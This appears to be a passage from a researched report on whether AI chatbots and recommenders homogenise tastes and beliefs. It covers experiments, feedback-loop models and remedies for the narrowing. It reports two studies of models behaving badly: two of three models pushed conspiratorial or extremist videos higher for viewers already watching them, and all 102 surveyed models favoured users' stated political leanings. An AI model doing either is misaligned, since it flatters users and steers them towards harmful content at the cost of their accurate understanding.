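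The book results also show that popularity alone is an incomplete measure of homogenisation. GPT-4 recommended only about half as many different books as the collaborative filter, and spread its recommendations over them much less evenly, yet the average popularity of its choices was slightly lower. It often gave different people the same books, but these seem not to have been the most popular books among these Facebook users.

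GPT-4 was better than any conventional system at predicting which books people would like, close to the best on music, and considerably worse on films. Its range of book recommendations was also narrower, so wider coverage does not necessarily benefit users.

Users with little history more closely resemble someone who opens a new chat and asks for a film. Among people with no more than ten recorded choices, GPT-4 again recommended less popular books and music than the collaborative filter, but more popular films (an average of 103 compared with 65). The film result is weak evidence because, judging by the reported scores, this group contained only about 13 people.

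The comparison is limited because both models are several generations old and ordinary users do not paste in a full list of everything they have liked. The researchers also removed recommendations that were not in the catalogue, although none of these were among the first ten. They measured variety across all users' lists, not within each list, so the results don't show whether GPT-4 would give one person a broader mix of genres than a conventional recommender. GPT-4 may also have seen the data in training. Di Palma and colleagues cite research that found GPT-4 had memorised about 81 per cent of a larger MovieLens dataset.

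Ghasemian and colleagues tested newer models and did examine the videos within each list, but for their political content. They used 9,848 short stretches of real YouTube viewing by 97 people, along with the 30 videos that YouTube's sidebar offered after each stretch. Three language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, reordered each set of 30 videos using summaries of what the person had just watched. The researchers then compared each new order with YouTube's own.

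When told only to personalise, the models ranked videos higher if their subjects were closer to those the viewer had recently watched, but also narrowed the range of political positions near the top of the list. For viewers whose histories already contained conspiratorial or extremist videos, two of the three models moved more of that material up the list. In tests with invented histories, a video's subject affected its ranking more than its political side did for videos about abortion and immigration, but the reverse was true for videos about elections.

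This is the clearest sign that replacing a conventional ranking with a language model can increase narrowing, because both ranked the same videos for the same users. But the comparison covers only the order of a list, and nobody watched the reordered videos. It also favours the language models on relevance, which the researchers measured by how similar a video's content was to what people had recently watched or went on to watch. A model that reads summaries can assess that similarity well, whereas YouTube's system may have been optimised for other goals.

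### What carries over to chatbots

With both technologies, breadth and distinctiveness can move in opposite directions. The personalised agent that Matz and colleagues tested on films, books and podcasts tended to move them in the same directions as personalisation on Spotify did, while their generic agent, when it chose all items at once, had effects more like those in Lee and Hosanagar's experiment. Neither personalisation nor AI has a single effect, because the result depends on what the system has learned about the user and how it picks items.

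The MovieLens and YouTube results also show why studies of chatbots need a comparison group. If a company found that its regular users asked about fewer subjects each month, it could not attribute the decline to the chatbot unless it knew how the interests of similar people changed without one.

The weak effects of political feeds, including the null results from Facebook, are a poor guide to how much a persuasive chatbot can shift opinions. A feed selects messages that other people wrote for a general audience, whereas a chatbot writes its own and can respond to what the user has just said. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, a few minutes with a one-sided chatbot shifted opinions, although the measures differ too much for an exact comparison with the feed studies.

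Chatbots also probably would not drop an old preference as YouTube's sidebar did. The sidebar responds to recent viewing, so new behaviour soon replaces old. A memory such as "prefers thrillers" can stay stored until something contradicts it, and the models in HorizonBench often relied on preferences that the simulated user no longer had. However, someone can tell a chatbot in one sentence that their tastes have changed, while the YouTube bots had to watch about 30 videos to signal the same change.

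The process by which recommender systems make popular items more popular does not apply directly to language models either. A collaborative filter takes each purchase into account, but a language model does not normally change when a user accepts its suggestion, so a similar feedback loop would have to involve memory, web search or later training.

The biggest gap is the lack of a chatbot equivalent of the Spotify experiment. A company could randomly assign many people to receive generic or personalised suggestions for several weeks, record what they chose in the chatbot and elsewhere, and continue measuring after the suggestions stopped. The last step is especially important because without it, the Spotify researchers could not have distinguished a temporary response to what was on the screen from a lasting change in taste.

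## Can narrowing feed on itself?

Narrowing can feed on itself in simulations, but nobody has yet observed a complete loop among real users. In such a loop, people may absorb a chatbot's words and ideas, their later writing and choices may become training data, and the next model may then learn from a narrower range than the last one did. Researchers have evidence for some of these steps separately. How much the range would shrink depends largely on how many new ideas people keep adding, which most studies assume rather than measure.

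### Recommenders that learn from their own influence

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated the loop for recommender systems in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. In each round, 100 users each picked one item, and ten new items arrived. Users had fixed tastes and could judge fairly well what they would enjoy, but they also favoured items near the top of the list. An item in tenth place had to look more than six times as appealing as the one in first place to be chosen.

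The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much their choices overlapped. The baseline was an ideal recommender that ranked items by how much each user would enjoy them. When ordinary recommenders were trained only once, on choices made before they began operating, the overlap rose slightly above the baseline and then returned to it. When they were retrained every round on all past choices, the overlap kept growing without a matching gain in enjoyment. The users who lost the most enjoyment tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their partner's.

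The retrained systems went wrong because they could not distinguish films people picked for their own sake from films they picked because they were at the top of the list. The result held when the researchers varied how strongly position affected choices, but all the users were simulated.

Retraining does not have to cause drift. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and gives videos with high predictions more prominent places, which makes people watch them for longer. If $q$ is the video's quality and $f_t$ the current prediction, then in the simplest case the next prediction is

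$$f_{t+1}=\alpha q+\beta f_t$$

where $\alpha$ is the influence of quality and $\beta$ that of the platform's own prediction. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.9$, the platform has nine times as much influence as quality, yet the prediction still converges on $q$, because each round removes a tenth of the remaining error. If $\beta$ is above 1, the error grows unless the developer penalises large predictions.

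Hardt assumes that every video keeps generating enough data to measure the average outcome exactly. A real recommender gets little data about items it ranks so low that nobody picks them, which may be why Chaney and colleagues found a less reassuring result.

### The pull of a model and the supply of new ideas

People's views converge if, in each round, everyone moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards a shared model's view and developers then retrain the model to match the population's average. As with a single conversation, each round multiplies the standard deviation $\sigma$ of those views by $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the variance $\sigma^2$ falls by 19 per cent a round. After ten rounds, $0.9^{20}$ of it remains, or about 12 per cent.

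Retraining does not cause this convergence, because the variance would fall just as fast if developers never updated the model. It only changes where people end up, from the model's original view to their own average. The loop itself would speed up narrowing only if something else happened, such as the model exaggerating the majority's view or people producing fewer ideas of their own.

People also have experiences that owe nothing to the model. If these add independent variation with variance $\tau^2$ in each round, the variance after one round is

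$$\sigma'^2=(1-\lambda)^2\sigma^2+\tau^2\qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad \sigma_\infty^2=\frac{\tau^2}{1-(1-\lambda)^2}$$

| Fraction moved each round ($\lambda$) | New variance each round ($\tau^2$) | Variance after ten rounds | Variance in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

*Calculated from the formulas above, with a starting variance of 1.*

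In the third row, opinions stay as varied as they were, although everyone moves towards the model in every round. Doubling the pull roughly halves the long-run variance, and halving the supply of new ideas halves it exactly. Nobody has measured either quantity for chatbot users. The calculation treats the two as unrelated, which may be wrong. A chatbot could reduce the supply of new ideas by giving people less reason to work things out, or increase it by introducing them to unfamiliar material.

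### One norm or many

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* gives a fuller account for writing style. Each writer keeps returning to a preferred style, so differences between writers do not disappear. If everyone gives weight $c$ to a shared model's style, the long-run difference between any two writers is $1-c$ times the difference between their preferred styles. As in the simple model, retraining on the writers' own texts moves the common norm but leaves these differences unchanged.

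Personalised models lead to a separate equilibrium for each writer. The differences shrink by a factor of

$$\frac{1-c}{1-\rho c}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of each model's new training text that comes from its own user and not from the whole population. With $c=0.5$, a shared model halves the differences. Personalised models with $\rho=2/3$ preserve three-quarters of them, and with $\rho=1$ nothing is lost, because each assistant learns to write exactly as its user prefers.

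These results assume that all writers give the model the same weight. In the paper's simulations, where the weights varied, retraining a shared model reduced diversity faster and further than leaving it fixed.

The paper also analyses why people might conform more than is good for the group. A writer who conforms gains clarity but leaves other writers with less to stand out from, and has no reason to take that loss into account. If nobody values distinctiveness, convergence does no harm. These results rest on assumed preferences and synthetic simulations, with no estimates of $c$ or $\rho$ from real writers. The measure also covers only differences between writers, not variety within each person's writing.

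### Who supplies new knowledge?

When developers train each model on the output of the one before, rare material tends to disappear first, a process known as *model collapse*. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) demonstrated this with the text of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and very simple models that predict each word from the previous two. After 12 generations without new human text, the number of the book's rarer words in the training text had fallen to 20 per cent of its starting level. With 10 per cent human text in each generation, it fell to 49 per cent, and with half, to 86 per cent. Any share of new human text stopped the decline, and keeping all the earlier training text prevented the loss altogether.

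Developers can therefore protect old knowledge by keeping old data, but new knowledge depends on people continuing to find things out, which they may do less if asking a chatbot is easier.

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulated this choice. In each round, 25 people could pay to draw a sample from the full range of knowledge, pay less for an AI sample from the middle of the range, or do nothing. Public knowledge consisted of the 100 most recent samples. People earned more if their sample brought public knowledge closer to the truth, so they could profit from rare knowledge that others had neglected if they noticed its value.

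Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full samples, 0.22 when they were 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 when they were half the price. Rare knowledge survived better when people learned its value quickly.

The default settings are severe, since the AI leaves out more than 40 per cent of what there is to know. When it left out only the most extreme knowledge, the effect was minimal. The range of the AI's samples also never widens as technology improves, whereas Wright and colleagues found that most families of real models have come to offer a wider range of claims. The progressive collapse also depends on the assumption that each new generation mistakes the knowledge it inherits for the whole range. Without that assumption, some rare knowledge was lost, but the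 loss did not grow over time.

In a second model, from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, general knowledge can decline even if the AI's answers are not narrow. When people work out what to do in their own situation, they also add a little to the community's general knowledge. An AI agent that gives good personal advice removes the need for that effort. According to MIT's summary, moderately accurate AI can make people better off, but very accurate AI can push general knowledge below a threshold, after which knowledge and the incentive to learn decline together.

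*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the risk is real but points out that the result depends on how much people reduce their effort as AI improves, which the modellers did not measure. It also questions the model's assumption that AI can't create general knowledge.

Le reaches a less drastic conclusion from a model in which people can either ask a chatbot or investigate for themselves at a cost. If investigating costs 30 per cent of what a right answer is worth, the chatbot's accuracy settles at 70 per cent. Above that level, more people ask the chatbot, so they supply less new knowledge and its accuracy falls. Below it, more people investigate and accuracy recovers. If users can check the chatbot's answers for 5 per cent of what a right answer is worth, accuracy settles at about 93 per cent. Nobody has tested these predictions on real users either.

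### Beliefs that become locked in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* proposes a feedback loop that makes people overconfident as well as more similar in their views. Users tell a model what they think, the model repeats their combined opinion, and users take this as independent evidence, so they count their own views twice.

In the mathematical version, $N-1$ people and one model estimate an unknown quantity, and each person keeps making new, unbiased measurements. If the model gives weight $a$ to each person's reported belief and each person gives weight $b$ to the model's, the group becomes certain of a false value when

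$$(N-1)\,a\,b>1$$

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. If the model's weight on each person stays the same as the number of people grows, a chatbot with a billion users would seem to meet the condition easily. If the model instead averaged its users' views, so that $a=1/(N-1)$, the condition would become $b>1$, meaning that people would have to trust the model's stated belief more than their own.

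In the paper's simulations, GPT-4.1 nano played both the 100 users and the authority that summarised their beliefs. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics, not just the one about Ginsburg. Some convergence was almost inevitable, since the agents were told to consult and trust the same source and received no outside evidence. The move to an extreme is more surprising, because simple averaging would have left them in the middle. But it may reflect how GPT-4.1 nano responds to confident statements rather than how people do.

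The researchers also looked for a feedback loop in WildChat by measuring how varied the concepts were in a year of messages from 167,062 people, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. For one of these switches, four of the other five measures showed no significant change. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the falls were significant.

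This is weak evidence of a loop. A new version can change what people ask about because it is better at some tasks, even if it learned nothing from earlier users. Less varied messages also don't show that people's beliefs have become less varied. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary.

### A faster loop through web search

A chatbot that searches the web could encounter its own output without any retraining. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) gave each model real web pages and had it answer the same question ten times. They then had the model turn one of its answers into an article, replaced one of the web pages with it, and repeated the process.

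One question was who the best current streamers were on Twitch, a live video site. The ten original answers listed different sets of streamers, but after five rounds all ten listed exactly the same people. One streamer who had appeared in half the original answers was now in every answer, and another who had appeared often was in none. When the researchers repeated the simulation, different streamers remained, so which ones remained was partly due to chance.

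Of 1,528 simulations of several kinds, 79.6 per cent ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. A single article could start this narrowing, because models cited their own articles more often than other pages, even after the researchers controlled for quality.

Druck and Smith, who work for the marketing company Graphite Growth, did not simulate other people publishing new pages. In two of their three kinds of simulation, they also placed the model's articles directly among its sources, though a real search engine might not have returned them. The study shows that the loop can happen quickly under these conditions, but not how often it happens on the web.

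### Does variety among models help?

If one model loses information, others might still have it. Hodel and West (2025) tested this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, using groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among the models in each group, pooled the text the models generated, and redistributed it for the next round of training. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

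A single model did best at first, when all the training text was real, but deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 began badly and improved. Averaged over ten rounds, a group of four did best, and the best group size rose with more rounds. With larger models, the best group size was 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round reduced the differences between groups but had little effect on which group size did best.

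The experiment supports the idea that having several models can slow collapse, but each model in a larger group also trained on less of the degraded text. The researchers consider this part of the explanation, though their further tests suggest it does not explain the whole effect. They measured how accurately the models predicted text, not how varied their writing was, and used the number of models as the measure of diversity without checking how different the models remained. Chatbots from different companies often give the same answers, so a market with ten of them may have much less protection than one with ten distinct models.

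### What would confirm a loop

Plenty of AI text will be available for training later models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 per cent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share was 27.5 per cent on the least connected sites and 11.6 per cent on the most central ones. These figures don't show how much of this text developers use to train models, and an edited page may still contain its author's own ideas.

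Some evidence suggests that people also pick up models' words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", abruptly became more common after its release, and the analysis attributed the rise to ChatGPT after estimating what would have happened without it. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate increase in the use of such words in unscripted speech, but notes that some were probably spreading already and that models may only have amplified the trend. Published writing has also become more uniform, though the cause is uncertain.

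No study has followed an effect from a model to its users, into the next model's training data and on to that model's users. To do so, a company could randomly assign people to two versions of a chatbot that differ in some harmless preference, such as which recipes they suggest. It could then train a successor to each version on that group's later writing and choices, keep everything else the same, and give the successors to new users. The loop would be reinforcing itself if the difference between the versions grew with each generation, whereas a shrinking difference would mean that other influences were stronger.

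*The Lock-in Hypothesis* likewise recommends randomised trials by AI companies. For outside researchers, it suggests a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. This could test how the altered answers affect people, but not how they affect the company's next model.

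## What widens the range again, and at what cost?

Users can get more varied answers by asking for several at once, and developers can train models to vary their answers without an obvious loss of quality. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on models' answers and simulated shoppers, so it is less clear how much they widen the range of what people choose. In one test of car recommendations, adding variety made the recommendations slightly less relevant when shoppers gave few details, and the loss was larger when they gave many.

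### Asking differently

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, using a plain request and five rewordings. One rewording added the word "creative", two others asked for originality, and a fourth told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The fifth told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model for every combination of topic and wording.

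All five rewordings made the embeddings more varied. The main measure, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions the embeddings spread over. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising effective rank from 17.4 to 28.9 within single models and from 43.7 to 120.2 when all the models' answers were pooled.

The gain in ideas was much less certain. When a language model labelled the main idea of each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt, a change that was not statistically significant. The most common idea fell from 48 per cent of the answers the labeller could classify to about 35 per cent under the strongest rewordings. But the share of answers the labeller could not classify roughly doubled, from 20 per cent to between 39 and 45 per cent. Some of those answers may have been original and others merely obscure, and the researchers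 did not test whether quality suffered.

Rewording also did less to make the models differ from one another. The effective rank of the models' average answers rose only from 6.5 to 8.1, and another measure did not increase. Two people who ask different chatbots for something unusual may therefore still get similar answers. Similarly, when the models in Parikh's census avoided ketchup, they tended to agree on mustard.

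Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their account of typicality bias, asks for several answers and the probability of each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this example:

> Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities.

The user, or a program, then draws one joke at random according to those probabilities. The prompt helps because the most typical reply to a request for one joke is the model's favourite, while the most typical list of five contains five different jokes. If the model gave them probabilities of 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 per cent, drawing from the list would produce an effective number of 4.4 jokes, compared with 1 for a model that always told its favourite.

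Asking for a list may matter more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a simpler request for all the answers. On a set of simple questions, with up to 20 answers allowed, GPT-4o's coverage was 67 per cent with the simpler request, 62 per cent when that request also asked for probabilities, and 56 per cent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Someone using an ordinary chatbot can therefore probably just ask for a list.

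A longer list takes more time to read, and its later items may be worse. It also gives each user more options but may not make users less alike, since a million people could receive the same five jokes. One way round this is to get randomness from outside the model. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) mentions String Seed of Thought, a technique that does this by adding random strings.

### Why sampling settings do little

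Raising the temperature often makes little difference because a tuned model's preference is too strong. It also makes every word less predictable, even though the model may settle on an idea, such as a river, at a single word. The sentence can therefore become ungrammatical before the idea changes.

Min-p is a sampling rule meant to prevent such nonsense. It discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. If the fraction is a tenth and "river" still has a probability of 95 per cent after any temperature adjustment, the rule discards everything below 9.5 per cent, which leaves only "river". Min-p therefore removes the alternatives when the model most strongly favours one token.

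Jiang and colleagues found that answers were still very similar with min-p, and concluded that developers need to restore variety during training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling rule is not evidence about prompts. They also doubt that min-p increases variety. In an earlier paper, Schaeffer and others reanalysed human ratings collected by min-p's own developers and found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them. The objection about prompts is sound, but it doesn't show that prompting is enough, given how little their own rewordings changed the number of ideas.

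### Training for difference as well as quality

Training can address the cause more directly. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a method called DARLING, which changes the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier judges which of them mean the same thing. For answer $y_i$ among $n$ answers, the new reward is in essence

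$$r_{\text{new}}(y_i)=r(y_i)\times\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(y_i,y_j)$$

where $r$ is the usual quality score and $d$ is 1 if two answers differ in meaning and 0 if they don't. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so it keeps two-thirds of its quality score, while the other jokes keep all of theirs. Because the method multiplies the two parts, a terrible joke earns little however unusual it is.

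A simplified case shows how this differs from ordinary training. Suppose a model has only two ideas, A and B, with quality scores $q_A$ and $q_B$, and uses A with probability $p$. In a large sample, an answer based on A differs from a share $1-p$ of the others, and one based on B from a share $p$. Without a penalty for departing from the reference model, the two rewards balance when

$$q_A(1-p)=q_B\,p\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q_A}{q_A+q_B}$$

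Two equally good ideas end up equally common, even if one was far more common at the start, whereas the standard objective would have kept it more common. But the formula also keeps worse ideas in use. If idea A scores 0.9 and idea B scores 0.3, the model still uses B a quarter of the time.

In the actual experiments, Li and colleagues found no such loss of quality on average.

| | Distinct answers, 8B model | Win rate, 8B model | Distinct answers, 70B model | Win rate, 70B model |
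|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

*Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Distinct answers are those that differ in meaning among repeated answers to one prompt. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answers to a standard model's, adjusted for length. From Li and colleagues.*

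Ordinary reinforcement learning improved quality but reduced variety, while DARLING improved both. DARLING also did better than ordinary training across a range of temperatures. The researchers also report gains in competition mathematics, where a model that tries more approaches is more likely to find one that works.

The gain in variety may be somewhat inflated, because the classifier used in training and the one behind the benchmark learned from the same human-labelled data. AI judges also supplied the quality scores, and one of the researchers' own examples shows a problem that such scores can fail to reflect. A user asked for the name of one shop for a leather wallet and said they did not need the model's reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy, but each time it added several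 lines about warranties, photographs and card slots. The user therefore had to read an explanation they had declined, full of details that might be wrong.

Only developers can retrain a commercial model, but they could let users choose how varied its answers are. *PRISM* (2026) describes a training method intended to make a model's diversity controllable on demand, and *Forty Shades of Blue* trains a model to produce different kinds of answer in response to special tokens.

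### Lists with fewer near-duplicates

A system that recommends items from a catalogue can widen a list without changing the model. The usual method, *maximal marginal relevance*, builds the list one item at a time and penalises similarity to items already on it. For a request $q$ and a list so far $S$, each candidate $c$ scores

$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(q,c)-(1-\lambda)\max_{c'\in S}\text{sim}(c,c')$$

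where $\lambda$ sets the weight of relevance. Tran and colleagues used 0.85 in their car recommender. Suppose one car matches the request at 0.80 but has a similarity of 0.95 to a car already on the list, and another matches at 0.74 with a similarity of only 0.40. The first scores 0.54 and the second 0.57, so the less relevant but more distinctive car gets the place.

The researchers tested the penalty with 150 simulated shoppers. Short requests, such as one for a used SUV under $30,000, had fewer than ten words, while long ones had up to 120 and included the shopper's likes and dislikes.

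| Request | Similarity penalty | Variety within the list | Suitable cars among the nine shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | With | 0.779 | 90.3% |
| Short | Without | 0.279 | 91.8% |
| Long | With | 0.412 | 74.4% |
| Long | Without | 0.241 | 83.7% |

*From Tran and colleagues, for lists ranked by similarity to the request.*

For short requests, the penalty nearly tripled variety and reduced the average number of suitable cars in a list of nine by about a seventh of a car, a difference well within the variation between runs. For long requests, it reduced that number by almost one car and added less variety. This makes sense because a shopper who has specified little could be happy with many cars, while a detailed request rules most of them out. A second ranking method also reduced relevance only for long requests.

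An AI judge assessed each car separately, so nine nearly identical cars could all count as suitable. This scoring captures any loss of suitability from adding variety, but not the benefit of having different cars to compare. Another way to handle vague requests is to ask about them, which Tran and colleagues tried in a small pilot with real people. Nine of 12 participants preferred the version that asked two questions before recommending anything, and ten ranked the version with no questions last.

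### Getting people to try something unfamiliar

People may ignore the unfamiliar items on a varied list. Zhou and colleagues tried to change this by having either one or three AI agents explain the films on a mixed list. On average, people selected a more diverse set of films with three agents (Shannon diversity of 0.92) than with one (0.76), and their ratings of the films did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

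It is doubtful that the explanations widened anyone's own choices. The researchers describe their diversity score as a measure of the group's pooled selections, and they found no significant difference when they calculated diversity for each participant. The pooled entropy of 0.92 also seems low for 50 people with different tastes, since it is equivalent to about 2.5 equally common genres. The safest conclusion is that three perspectives made the films seem fresher without making people like them less.

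The higher participants scored for conscientiousness on a personality questionnaire, the less the three agents improved their view of how well the films had been chosen. The researchers suggest that conscientious people want an efficient answer and may see a discussion as indecision.

There may also be a limit to how much novelty people want. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) used film and music records to test whether more varied recommendations better predicted what people chose next. The benefit usually levelled off or reversed, and did so earlier for people with short histories. But the people in the data never saw these recommendations. An unfamiliar suggestion counted as correct only if the person had chosen it anyway, so the test can't show how people would have responded to it. The result for short histories may also partly reflect noise. The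 researchers set each person's limit at the first increase in variety that brought no gain, and with little data this can easily happen early by chance.

### The rules companies set themselves

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026 and made human agency one of its five main values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves. Under the spec, models should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not adopt one just because it guesses the user would like it.

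The Spec applies similar reasoning to choices. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may point out an overlooked consequence, but should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice as a choice the user has made. Mowshowitz summarises the new guidance on context as saying that models should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. If a user once said she loved Pat Metheny's music, a model that followed this guidance would not name him to represent France for that reason.

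OpenAI also doesn't want its models to pursue the good of society on their own initiative. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that training them to obey or refuse instructions on that basis would leave the company settling moral questions for everyone. It seems to follow that a chatbot should not give someone a worse recommendation just to keep the public's tastes varied.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude. It plays a central part in training, but the company accepts that Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude departs from the constitution, for example in system cards, its reports on individual models.

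OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. According to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI has tested how well its models follow an earlier version, which already told them not to steer users with an agenda. Conlon and Schwardmann's survey, in which all 102 models favoured the user's stated leaning, is an indirect outside check on objectivity. However, it predates the October revision, and someone who mentions a leaning may reasonably want help with it.

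A rule on objectivity would not prevent homogenisation, even if chatbots followed it perfectly. A chatbot could be fair to each user and still recommend the same film to all of them. To detect that, a company would have to report how varied its model's answers are, as well as how good they are.

### One clear answer or several?

The strongest argument against more variety is that the extra options may be worse or false. A model trained only to produce as many different claims as possible could succeed by inventing things. When a question has one correct answer, such as a drug dose or the date of a treaty, a chatbot should give that answer every time and state any real uncertainty. Retrieval is a better way to widen the range of factual answers than random sampling, because users can check the extra claims against the retrieved sources.

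For matters of taste and invention, a model can vary its answers between users without adding variety within each reply. If it has five equally good ideas for a Mother's Day present, it can pick one at random for each person who asks. People then get different suggestions without having to read a longer answer or accept a worse idea. This should be the default for jokes, names, story ideas and similar requests. It works only if the ideas are about equally good, and a model or its reward system may rate them inaccurately.

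Several options in one reply take more effort to read, so they need a better reason. One good reason is a vague request. In the car experiment, two or three clearly different suggestions would let a buyer discover what they care about. Another is a decision that depends on values, such as whether to move to another city for a job. A contested political question should also get more than one serious position by default, even if the user's wording favours one side. But someone who asks for a single suggestion should get just one, and the system can still give different people different suggestions.

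Users should decide how adventurous the suggestions are and how much weight the chatbot gives to their remembered tastes. The same person may want a familiar comedy on Friday and something strange on Sunday, and the chatbot can't reliably infer which from a profile. However, a setting hidden in a menu will help only the few people who look for it. A chatbot could instead offer clickable choices, as Xie and Qi's assistant did. It could put two buttons under each recommendation, one for more like it and one for something different.
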